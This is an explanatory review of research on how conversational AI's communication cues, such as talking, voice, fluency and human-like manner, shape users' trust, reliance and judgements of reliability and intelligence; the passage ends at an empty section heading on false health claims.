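# How an AI's way of communicating shapes users' trust and their judgements of its reliability and intelligence

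## What does it mean to trust an AI the right amount?

A conversational AI is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language, in writing or aloud. Most current chatbots and assistants produce their answers with a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text. Users usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they often cannot check it themselves. They therefore judge it partly by how the AI communicates, such as whether it explains itself, asks questions, speaks in a voice, writes fluently or seems friendly. A communication cue is any such feature of how the AI communicates, as opposed to whether its answer is correct. Psychologists and computer scientists study how these cues affect people's opinion of an AI and their use of its answers.

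Most of the field's vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed that research, and researchers still use it as a starting point. It begins with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Telling people to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have prevented only some of these failures.

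### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting an answer or acting on it. Lee and See distinguished the two using an older theory in social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour unless circumstances prevent it, as they often do. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand.

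People's reliance on an AI doesn't always match their trust in it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on the AI. They rated the experts higher as sources of knowledge but found social barriers to consulting them. Interviews like these can't show how common this pattern is, but they do show that people can have a low opinion of a chatbot and still use it heavily. Experiments also show that when an AI asks its users questions, they may treat its answers differently while their stated trust stays the same.

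Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act, so each has its own errors. Users over-trust an AI when their attitude towards it is more favourable than its reliability warrants. They over-rely on it when they accept its wrong answers, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones.

Trust in an AI is judged by its calibration, which is how closely a person's trust or confidence matches the AI's actual reliability. Actual reliability is how often the AI is right on the kind of task at hand, while perceived reliability is how often the user believes it is right. Someone who thinks a chatbot gets nine in ten legal questions right, when it gets seven, is poorly calibrated and over-trusts it.

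Lee and See added two refinements that matter for chatbots. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. If an AI is 95% accurate on one subject and 60% on another, but a user trusts it almost equally on both, resolution is poor, even if the user's average level of trust is about right. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. A user whose trust is highly specific might accept a chatbot's translation but still look up the date it gives for a treaty.

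They also described three bases of trust: performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). People use what they believe about one to judge another, for example when they predict a system's performance from their understanding of how it works. A user can therefore take an explanation as evidence about process, or a friendly tone as evidence about purpose, and infer good performance from either. The inference is sound only where the explanation or tone actually varies with the AI's accuracy.

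### Asking people what they think

Perceived reliability is the easiest of these judgements to check against the facts. Researchers ask users how many of the AI's answers were right, or how likely a given answer is to be right, and compare these estimates with the true figures.

Researchers often measure trust itself with the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) prints the version that its participants completed after working with an LLM, rating each statement from 1 to 7. Five statements express suspicion, such as that the system is deceptive or that the user is wary of it. The other seven include being confident in the system, finding it dependable, and being familiar with it, though familiarity is arguably different from trust. According to the review *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath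 and colleagues validated the scale for current AI in 2025 and made a three-item short form. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short form predicted users' intention to rely on it.

That is decent evidence that the scales measure something real, but it doesn't establish what the right score would be. An average of 5 out of 7 corresponds to no particular rate of correct answers, so a trust score alone cannot show whether users trust a system too much. *Beyond AI Literacy* makes the same point about judgement, arguing that good judgement means adjusting trust to evidence about the system's performance and acting in a way that suits the risk of the task.

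Perceived intelligence is how capable or clever the user judges the AI to be. A standard questionnaire for measuring it comes from robotics. In *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) assembled a set of short scales called Godspeed. To measure perceived intelligence, people rate a robot from one to five between each pair of words: incompetent and competent, ignorant and knowledgeable, irresponsible and responsible, unintelligent and intelligent, foolish and sensible. The score is the average of the five ratings. Another Godspeed scale measures anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human.

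In three earlier studies, the intelligence items had an internal consistency between 0.75 and 0.77, where 0.7 is the usual minimum, so people who gave a high rating on one pair tended to do so on the others. This consistency doesn't show whether the five pairs measure perceived intelligence or just a generally good impression. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, in *Godspeed scale* (2024), noted that the original paper reported reliability but no test of the scale's factor structure (whether the items measure one quantity) or of its validity. Bartneck (2015) compared 18 Godspeed studies of a single robot, the NAO, and found contradictory results on how the robot's behaviour and the setting affected its ratings.

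Bartneck and colleagues recommended using the scores for comparisons rather than reading them as absolute values. Comparisons are mostly what an experiment on communication cues needs. If two groups see the same answers but only one group sees the cue, a difference in their ratings comes from the cue. Bartneck and colleagues also warned that users can find patterns in a robot's more or less random behaviour and mistake them for intelligence, at least for a while.

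### Watching what people do

Researchers measure reliance by recording whether people accept the AI's answers. The acceptance rate is not much use on its own, because whether it is sensible to accept 80% of answers depends on how accurate the AI is. Researchers therefore usually plant errors, so that they know which answers are wrong and can count separately how often people accept right answers and wrong ones.

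*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) is a clear example of the method. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an LLM's answer to each. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the material but mostly could not solve the problems, and they earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. Those who saw only the question and the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, accepting 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones.

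*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that accepting an AI's answer is not a sign of reliance if the user reached the same answer independently. Palod and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions that were too hard for most of their participants. Researchers can also have people answer first, show them the AI's answer, and look only at the cases where the two differ.

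*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this across ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so people's reluctance to switch caused more errors than it prevented. This is evidence against the idea that people always rely on AI too much. But these people had already chosen an answer and could do the task to some degree, and most of the systems were classifiers that gave a verdict without any conversation, so the result may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot because they have no idea of the answer.

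Another measure is checking behaviour, meaning whether users ask for a source, dispute an answer or look it up. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined this in 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of those replies, the user either checked the answer, with a question like "What is your source?", or challenged it by asserting an error or proposing an alternative.

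A user who carries on without questioning an answer may trust it, may not care, or may be checking it in another window that the transcript does not record. Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were right, so their data cannot show how much of the acceptance was over-reliance. An LLM did the labelling, and the one person who reviewed a sample agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" ones. Real conversations show how often people visibly question an AI, but researchers still need to plant errors to find out whether people question the answers that are wrong.

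### Discrimination and acceptance bias

To judge whether a cue helps users, we need to know how it changes both the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. If both shares rise, users may only have become more willing to accept answers in general.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates the two possibilities. It helped to explain, for example, why radiologists in the 1940s classified the same X-rays differently: part of the reason was that some were readier than others to call an image positive. Applied to AI, the theory supposes that every answer strikes the user as more or less plausible, and that the user accepts it if its plausibility passes some threshold. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the two averages.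 Acceptance bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, because half the curve lies below the middle, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that users cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and higher values mean that they do it better. A negative c means that users tend to accept answers whatever their quality, and a positive c means that they tend to reject them. By these formulas, the participants in the study by Palod and colleagues who saw only questions and answers had a d' of about 0.16. For cases of disagreement in the datasets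 of Berger and colleagues, the formulas give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people were markedly reluctant to accept answers.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose that a chatbot's users accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and that its makers test two communication cues. A user makes a good decision by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

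| | Baseline | Cue 1 | Cue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.26 | −0.78 | −0.08 |
| *If the AI is right 80% of the time:* | | | |
| Good decisions per 100 | 66 | 74 | 74 |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| *If the AI is right 50% of the time:* | | | |
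| Good decisions per 100 | 60 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100 | 25 | 35 | 15 |

If an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, users judge 74 of the answers correctly under either cue. Under cue 1, they accept 68 of the right answers and reject 6 of the wrong ones. Under cue 2, they accept 60 and reject 14. But they accept 14 wrong answers under cue 1 and only 6 under cue 2, so cue 2 is better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a question about a drug dose.

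If the AI is right only half the time, cue 1 lowers the number of good decisions from 60 to 57.5, while cue 2 raises it to 72.5. Cue 1 made users accept the AI's answers more often without making them better at spotting errors, which improves decisions only when the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. Cue 2 did make them better at spotting errors, raising d' from about 0.5 to 1.2, so it helps at both levels of AI accuracy. An experiment that tested only the more accurate AI and reported only the number of good decisions would not show this difference between the cues.

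Simpler measures can mislead. Subtracting F from H gives 0.20 at baseline and 0.15 under cue 1, which suggests that cue 1 made users less discerning, even though d' hardly changed. Stanislaw and Todorov list this subtraction among the measures that mix discrimination with bias. Palod and colleagues measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This is useful and easy to understand, but it depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on the user. In the example, false trust under cue 1 is 45% when the AI is right half the time and 17% when it is right 80% of the time, although the rates at which users accept right and wrong answers don't change.

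The formulas separate discrimination from bias only if plausibility follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, with the same spread. Researchers cannot test that assumption with simple accept-or-reject data. The formulas can also fail when each participant judges only a few answers. For example, a participant who accepts all four right answers has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. Researchers commonly fix this by adding 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, which turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5. Alternatively, they pool several people's answers before calculating.

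More discrimination is always better, but the best bias depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the user. Berger and colleagues found that a neutral threshold works best when the two are about equally accurate, and a more accepting one works better when the AI is more accurate. In one of their datasets, people trying to pick out fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by taking more of its advice. In the invented example, where the AI is right 80% of the time, a user who accepted everything would make 80 good decisions in 100, more than with either cue. A user with the discrimination of cue 2 and a much more accepting threshold (c of about −1.2) would make about 83. If the AI were right only half the time, accepting everything would give only 50 good decisions, so a user needs to know how accurate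 the AI is to set the threshold well.

### How reliable is the AI in the first place?

In an experiment, the researcher fixes the AI's accuracy. Outside the laboratory, users have no single figure to match their trust to, because reliability changes with the task, and the same model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of this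 drop is to be expected, because a model that gets 3% of its answers wrong at random will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues chose their starting prompts partly because at least one of five models had failed them at least once in four tries, so the percentages do not represent performance on everyday questions. The more informative results are how far success rates dropped when models had to succeed consistently rather than in a single try, and which tasks they failed. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with it than with text. Models of this generation can do advanced mathematics. A person who can do advanced mathematics can also count mugs, and a user who expects the same of an AI will check it least on the tasks that look too easy to get wrong.

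## Why does an AI that talks back seem more reliable and intelligent?

*Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement* (Rezwana and Maher, 2022) compared two equally capable versions of Creative PenPal, a sketching program, only one of which talked to its users. Rezwana and Maher concluded that people see an AI as more reliable, personal and intelligent when it communicates with them. Their data support some parts of that conclusion better than others, and psychologists have several competing explanations for why it might be true.

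### The Creative PenPal experiment

Creative PenPal shows people sketches to give them ideas for a design. In the experiment, 38 adults, most of whom could barely draw, designed a chair for gamers and a shopping cart for the elderly, using a different version of the program for each. They had to use at least three of the program's ideas in each design. Half began with one version and half with the other.

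In both versions, users could click a button to ask for a sketch of the object itself, of something that looked like their own drawing, or of something related in theme, such as headphones for the gamers' chair. Neither version contained a working AI, though the participants believed they were using one. When users asked for something that looked like their drawing, a hidden person watched their shared screen and picked the closest match from 25 sketches. For other requests, the program picked a sketch at random from a prepared collection. This let Rezwana and Maher keep the "AI" equally capable in both versions.

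The button version only displayed each sketch with its name. The talking version added a cartoon pencil, which spoke in a slightly robotic voice while its words appeared as text. It introduced itself, offered to inspire the user and asked whether the user liked each sketch. If the user clicked "yes", the pencil looked happy. If the user clicked "no", it looked sad, apologised, promised not to show that sketch again and suggested asking for something more specific. At the end, it praised the user's work.

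After each task, participants filled in the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire for rating creative tools out of 100. The talking version averaged 80.9 and the button version 73.1 (p = 0.021, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the versions were equal). The index covers exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. The talking version scored higher on all six, but only the difference in collaboration was statistically significant (14.7 against 11.4 out of 20, p = 0.002). In interviews afterwards, 26 people preferred the talking version, 11 preferred the button version, and one had no preference. Nine of the 11 who preferred the buttons liked them because they were faster.

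### Did people find it more reliable?

The collaboration score is less informative than it looks. The index was designed for software that supports people's creativity, and its two statements about collaboration concern working with other people, so Rezwana and Maher replaced both with their own. Agreement that there was good and meaningful communication with the AI rose from 6.3 out of 10 for the button version to 8.3 for the talking one. Since only the talking version communicated, this mostly confirms that people noticed. Agreement that the AI was more like a partner than a tool rose from 5.0 to 6.4. That is a real change in how people saw the program, but nothing in the questionnaire measured how reliable or intelligent they thought it was.

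The words "reliable", "personal" and "intelligent" summarise what people said in the interviews. Five people remarked, without being asked, that the talking version felt more personal, but Rezwana and Maher do not report how many found it smarter or more reliable. Their main example of reliability is a participant who felt that the program guided them towards what they wanted to draw and that they reached a conclusion sooner, which is closer to usefulness. Another participant was reassured that the program had said it would not repeat a sketch. Nobody estimated how often the sketches were good, and Rezwana and Maher do not report whether people used more sketches from one version than the other. The experiment therefore did not measure perceived reliability or reliance, although Rezwana and Maher wrote that communication style affects how users "trust and rely on" an AI partner.

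The evidence on intelligence is a little better. Participants described the talking version as more advanced or more in tune with their thoughts. Six people spontaneously compared the button version to searching for images on Google, and one said they almost hadn't realised it was an AI. Another participant thought the talking version changed its images in response to feedback, but as Rezwana and Maher describe the program, clicking "no" only produced an apology, a promise not to repeat the sketch and a suggestion to be more specific. This participant seems to have credited it with an ability to learn that it didn't have.

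The experiment also can't show which cue was responsible, because the voice, text, face, questions, apologies and praise all came together. When people explained why the talking version felt like a partner, 24 mentioned that it talked to them, 11 that it asked for feedback and five mentioned the avatar. But people are not always right about what influenced them, and only experiments that vary the voice or the questions alone can separate their effects. The object could also have affected the results, because everyone used the buttons for the gamers' chair and the talking pencil for the shopping cart. Pilot tests suggested that the object made no difference, but the main experiment could not check this. Because everyone tried both versions, they could also easily guess what the researchers were interested in.

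Despite these problems, most people preferred one of two programs that drew on the same kinds of sketches, and many described it as a different kind of thing. Their impressions changed, although the program's ability stayed about the same.

Researchers have since tried to turn findings like this into advice for designers. Rezwana and Ford (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Communication in Co-Creativity*, reviewed 107 papers and proposed a framework called FAICO. Two earlier frameworks, COFI and UCCC, describe the whole interaction between a person and a creative AI, while FAICO deals with communication alone. It sets out five choices for the designer:

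- the channel, such as text or speech
- whether the AI starts an exchange or waits for the user
- whether it communicates during the work or outside it
- whether it explains, suggests or gives feedback
- its tone

Rezwana and Ford cite the PenPal study as evidence that communication improves users' perception of an AI. In *Improving User Experience with FAICO* (2025), they also warn that too much trust can make people rely too heavily on an AI and become less accurate themselves. But none of the framework's five choices addresses whether the AI's manner matches the quality of its contributions, so a designer could follow the framework and improve people's opinion of a poor system as easily as that of a good one.

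### Treating a computer like a person

The best-known explanation for results like these is that people react to computers as they would to other people. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed this idea in the 1990s and called it "computers are social actors". They argued that people evolved fast, automatic reactions to complex social behaviour because, for nearly all of human evolution, only living things, and mostly other humans, showed it. When a computer offers praise or an apology, it triggers those reactions, even though the user knows it's a machine. On this view, PenPal's users felt they had a partner because the program behaved like one. Nass and colleagues made a similar prediction about computers as teammates. Reeves and Nass claimed that everyone reacts this way, regardless of age or experience with computers.

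Their classic experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to give kinder opinions of an interviewer when that interviewer is the one asking. A computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. It had no face or voice and never called itself "I". The students then rated it on adjectives such as "competent", "knowledgeable" and "friendly". Those who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 9, compared with 4.5 from those who answered on an identical computer in another room.

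There were only 10 students in each of these groups. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts, and found no difference, with both groups averaging 5.7. Heyselaar argues that the original participants were reacting to something new. In the early 1990s they used computers for email and word processing, and had never used one that praised anybody. If that is right, people's social reactions to chatbots may also fade as chatbots become familiar.

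Heyselaar acknowledges that the null result may have another explanation. People now assume that computers are connected, so participants may have been polite on both machines. Both averages were close to the polite group's 5.6 in 1994, as this explanation would predict, although the new participants may just have liked the tutor more. An old-fashioned desktop tutor is also a poor stand-in for an LLM that holds a conversation. The replication is evidence against the claim that these reactions are automatic and the same for everyone, but it does not show that people have no social reactions to chatbots.

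A stronger version of the theory predicts that people will react to a machine just as they would to a person who behaves the same way. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this by combining 146 studies, published up to 2024, in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent, such as a chatbot or robot, that performed equally well. People rated the agents as less likeable and less competent than the humans. The difference in competence ratings averaged 0.46 standard deviations, which is small to medium. But people acted on their trust in both almost equally, with a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. They reported 0.11 standard deviations less trust in the agents, which was not a significant difference, though the data could not rule out a small one.

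So the theory fits the results for trust fairly well but fits those for perceived competence badly. When the agent and the human looked the same, the gap in perceived competence was no longer significant, which suggests that appearance caused part of it. The results varied a lot between studies, most of which involved a single short meeting.

People's responses also depend on what they believe they are talking to. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in text exchanges designed to build closeness quickly, with replies from either humans or an LLM. The LLM's replies created more closeness than the humans' did, but only when the researchers labelled the LLM's replies as human. If people responded automatically to social cues alone, the label should not have made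 a difference.

### The feeling that someone is there

Ten of PenPal's users said, without being asked, that they were aware of another presence while they drew. One said they paid more attention because someone was talking to them. Psychologists call this feeling of being with another social being "social presence". Many think that human-like cues increase social presence, which then makes people trust the AI more.

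There is decent evidence that human-like cues make a chatbot feel more socially present. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger had 868 people in Germany use a chatbot that communicated about science. The cues had this effect, and people who felt the presence more strongly also evaluated the chatbot more favourably. It is harder to establish that the feeling of presence causes the better evaluation, because researchers can randomly assign who sees a human-like cue but not who feels a presence. The cue may also make the conversation more fun, for example, and the fun may be what improves the evaluation.

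Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, repeatedly surveyed people who already used conversational AI, with 618 taking part in the first wave and 485 in the fourth and last. They asked whether users saw the AI as a tool or a social actor, whether they mainly typed or spoke to it, and how credible they found it. Within each wave, how people saw the AI was linked to how credible they found it through how much they enjoyed using it and how intelligent it seemed. Social presence was part of this link only in the first wave. Whether people typed or spoke was not linked to credibility through enjoyment, perceived intelligence or social presence.

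Klein and Utz then used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within the same person, and did not find the same chain of effects within individuals over time. One explanation is that people who like AI more rate it as more enjoyable, intelligent and credible, without any one of these judgements causing the others. Another is that the effects are real but happen within minutes, so a survey repeated much later would miss them.

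Research on children and robots has had similar problems. *Robots as Social Companions?* followed 400 children aged 8 and 9 over five waves. Children who saw a robot as more of a companion later felt more social presence only about half of the time, and feeling more presence generally did not lead them to see the robot as more of a companion.

The studies that Zhou and colleagues combined also give a reason to doubt that presence is the main source of trust. People felt that agents were less socially present than humans, by 0.28 standard deviations, but did not act as though they trusted agents less. This is not a strict test, because the presence and trust figures come from different sets of studies, and the presence figure is based on only nine.

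People who feel good about what they made with an AI may give it some of the credit and judge it smarter or more reliable as a result. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), people who did better at a task tended to rate the agent they had worked with as more benevolent, even when everything else was equal. Something similar could have happened with PenPal, whose talking version congratulated people on their work. In the interviews, 26 people said they enjoyed that version more, and 27 were satisfied with the design they had made with it. Nobody independently judged whether those designs were any better.

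### Seeing something human in the machine

Reeves and Nass distinguished the automatic reactions they described from anthropomorphism, which they took to involve believing that the machine has human traits. In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that people anthropomorphise a machine more when something about it brings their knowledge of other humans readily to mind, when they want to understand and predict what it will do, and when they lack human company. Unlike Reeves and Nass's theory, this one predicts that the same chatbot will seem more human to some people than to others. It should seem more human to users who are lonely or struggling to make sense of its behaviour.

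The theory also suggests that a cue works only if it reminds people of a human. *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents* tested combinations of cues in chatbots and found that adding more did not always help. Nonverbal cues on their own made a chatbot seem less human, but they made it seem more human when it also had verbal cues or a human identity. The results also depended on whether the chatbot's task was human-like or computer-like, and on how inclined the user was to anthropomorphise in general. These findings support the parts of the theory about cues and differences between people, but they provide no evidence about loneliness or the wish to predict the machine.

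In a doctoral thesis that combined three experiments with a meta-analysis, Li found that visual cues made a machine look more human, while verbal cues made it seem to have a more human mind. That fits the PenPal interviews, where people who felt they had a partner were far more likely to mention the talking than the cartoon pencil. Li's finding would also explain why talking might make a program seem more intelligent, since intelligence belongs to a mind.

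### What people already believe about machines

In the explanations so far, talking makes an AI seem more like a person. Talking may also make the system seem more like an AI. One PenPal user said that the talking version "felt like AI", and another compared it approvingly to Jarvis, the computer assistant in the Iron Man films. Rezwana and Maher suggest that Siri and Alexa have taught people to expect an AI to talk. The button version reminded people of a search engine, so they may have judged it as one, and judged the talking version by their beliefs about AI.

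Sundar's MAIN model, a 2008 theory from communication research, proposes that features of an interface bring to mind general beliefs, which people use as shortcuts when judging credibility. Someone who thinks machines are precise and impartial may trust an answer more when it obviously comes from a machine. Unlike the other theories, the model predicts that machine-like cues can increase trust. Silva Luna and colleagues found some support for this in an experiment with 862 people who read an article about AI but did not talk to one. Machine-like wording increased their trust in AI. Among people who used a chatbot, human-like cues increased trust through social presence. Which kind of cue increases trust may therefore depend on whether people are talking to an AI or only reading about one.

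If people judge an AI by what they already believe, changing their beliefs should change how they judge the same AI. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu et al., 2023) tested this with 310 people, who talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers first told a third of the participants that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, a third that it had no motives, and a third that it was manipulative. About half of each group then talked to GPT-3, an early LLM, and the rest to ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

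MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who were told the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. The descriptions changed people's ratings of GPT-3, according to the supplementary data for *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

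| What people were told | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: effective at giving mental-health advice | ELIZA: trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is caring | 5.13 | 4.52 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 3.65 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 3.58 | 2.02 |

A one-sentence introduction raised people's rating of GPT-3's advice by almost a point. None of ELIZA's ratings differed significantly between the groups, and people strongly agreed that it often said things that didn't make sense, whatever they had heard beforehand. A good introduction seems to help only when people can't easily tell from the AI's answers how good it is. LLMs now produce obvious nonsense much less often than GPT-3 did, so introductions may have more influence on how people see today's chatbots, but two chatbots are too few to establish a trend.

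Pataranutaporn and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, in which people's beliefs about the AI change how they talk to it, which changes how it replies. The evidence for this is clearer for negative beliefs than for positive ones. When people believed that GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative over the conversation. When they believed that it was caring, its replies became slightly more positive on one of two measures of sentiment, but their own messages did not change on either. People reported these beliefs after the conversation, so a bad conversation may have made some of them suspicious.

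### Does seeing a mind lead people to take its advice?

People may think that an AI can reason and remember, or that it can feel happiness and fear, and they can hold one belief without the other. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether each belief leads people to follow an AI's advice.

The 410 American participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw one presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. This advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which allowed the researchers to control its accuracy. Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. They gave it an average of 59 for those related to intelligence, such as reasoning and planning,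 and 12 for those related to experience, such as hope and guilt.

People took ChatGPT's advice more often when they attributed more intelligence to it, and less often when they attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, though this second connection was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so less suited to factual questions. They add that the pattern might be different for advice about relationships or mental health. They measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so the results do not prove that seeing an AI as intelligent causes people to follow its advice.

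People who thought that ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took its advice no more often, and perhaps slightly less (−0.10). A researcher who used only a questionnaire would have concluded that believing an AI is conscious makes people rely on it more. This is also a reason for caution about PenPal, for which we have only people's opinions.

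In this experiment, taking the advice barely improved people's accuracy, which rose from 62.7% to 63.1%. When ChatGPT's supposed choice differed from theirs, they switched to it 58% of the time. But the advice was about as accurate as they were, so in these disagreements it was right only about half the time. These averages imply that people could hardly tell right advice from wrong, since they accepted roughly 60% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice.

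People who happened to get more accurate advice from ChatGPT did not rate it as more intelligent or take its advice more often. They had little opportunity to learn how accurate the advice was, since nobody told them which answers were correct. ChatGPT's average intelligence rating was 58 out of 100 among people who rated it before seeing any of its advice, and 60 among those who rated it after all 40 questions.

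## Do conversational and fluent answers make errors more believable?

Creative PenPal's users thought more highly of it when it talked, but it made no factual claims, so there were no factual errors for them to miss. Researchers test whether a conversational manner makes errors more believable by showing people the same false statements in a chat and in some other form, and asking how credible they are. Experiments that also include true statements are more informative, because only they can show whether a chat makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones or just more willing to believe everything. Participants usually rate each answer instead of accepting or rejecting it, so researchers measure this ability by the gap between the average ratings of true and false statements.

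### The same words on a page, in a chat and aloud

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, run in the UK in 2023. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable they found short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as how many people died on the Titanic. One group read the answers on what looked like Wikipedia pages, another watched recordings of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched videos of an Alexa voice assistant speaking them. The wording was the same for everyone.

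Half of the answers each person saw were accurate, and the other half contained two to four errors. Some errors were factual, while others were contradictions that people could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it doesn't notice them. In the second experiment, half the participants saw versions without brand names, which made no difference to the results.

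| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 556 | 666 |
| Topics | 6 | 4 |
| Effect of format on average credibility | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Effect of format on the gap between accurate and inaccurate answers | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gap for the voice assistant, compared with the encyclopedia | Smaller (p < 0.001) | Smaller (p = 0.008) |
| Gap for the text chatbot, compared with the encyclopedia | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Smaller (p = 0.029) |
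| Gap for the voice assistant, compared with the text chatbot | Smaller (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.665) |

The effect sizes are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with a factor after excluding variation associated with the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small and 0.06 is medium.

The result is clearest for the voice assistant. In both experiments, people found its answers more credible than the same words on an encyclopedia page, and distinguished less between its accurate and inaccurate answers. Anderl and colleagues had expected this because listeners usually hear a sentence once, while readers can reread it.

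Anderl and colleagues conclude that a text chatbot's conversational nature makes errors harder to detect, even though its words stay on the screen. The effect was statistically significant only in the second of their two experiments, though both results are compatible with the same small effect. The recording may also have made a difference, because it revealed the answer at the speed ChatGPT typed it, while people could read the encyclopedia page at their own pace.

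In the first experiment, people who watched ChatGPT or Alexa say how many bones are in the human body rated the inaccurate answer slightly above the accurate one. That topic alone would have narrowed the gap between ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers for both ChatGPT and Alexa. Anderl and colleagues dropped it from the second experiment, and the gap still depended on the format, so the effect doesn't rest on one odd question.

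### False health claims in a chat and on a forum

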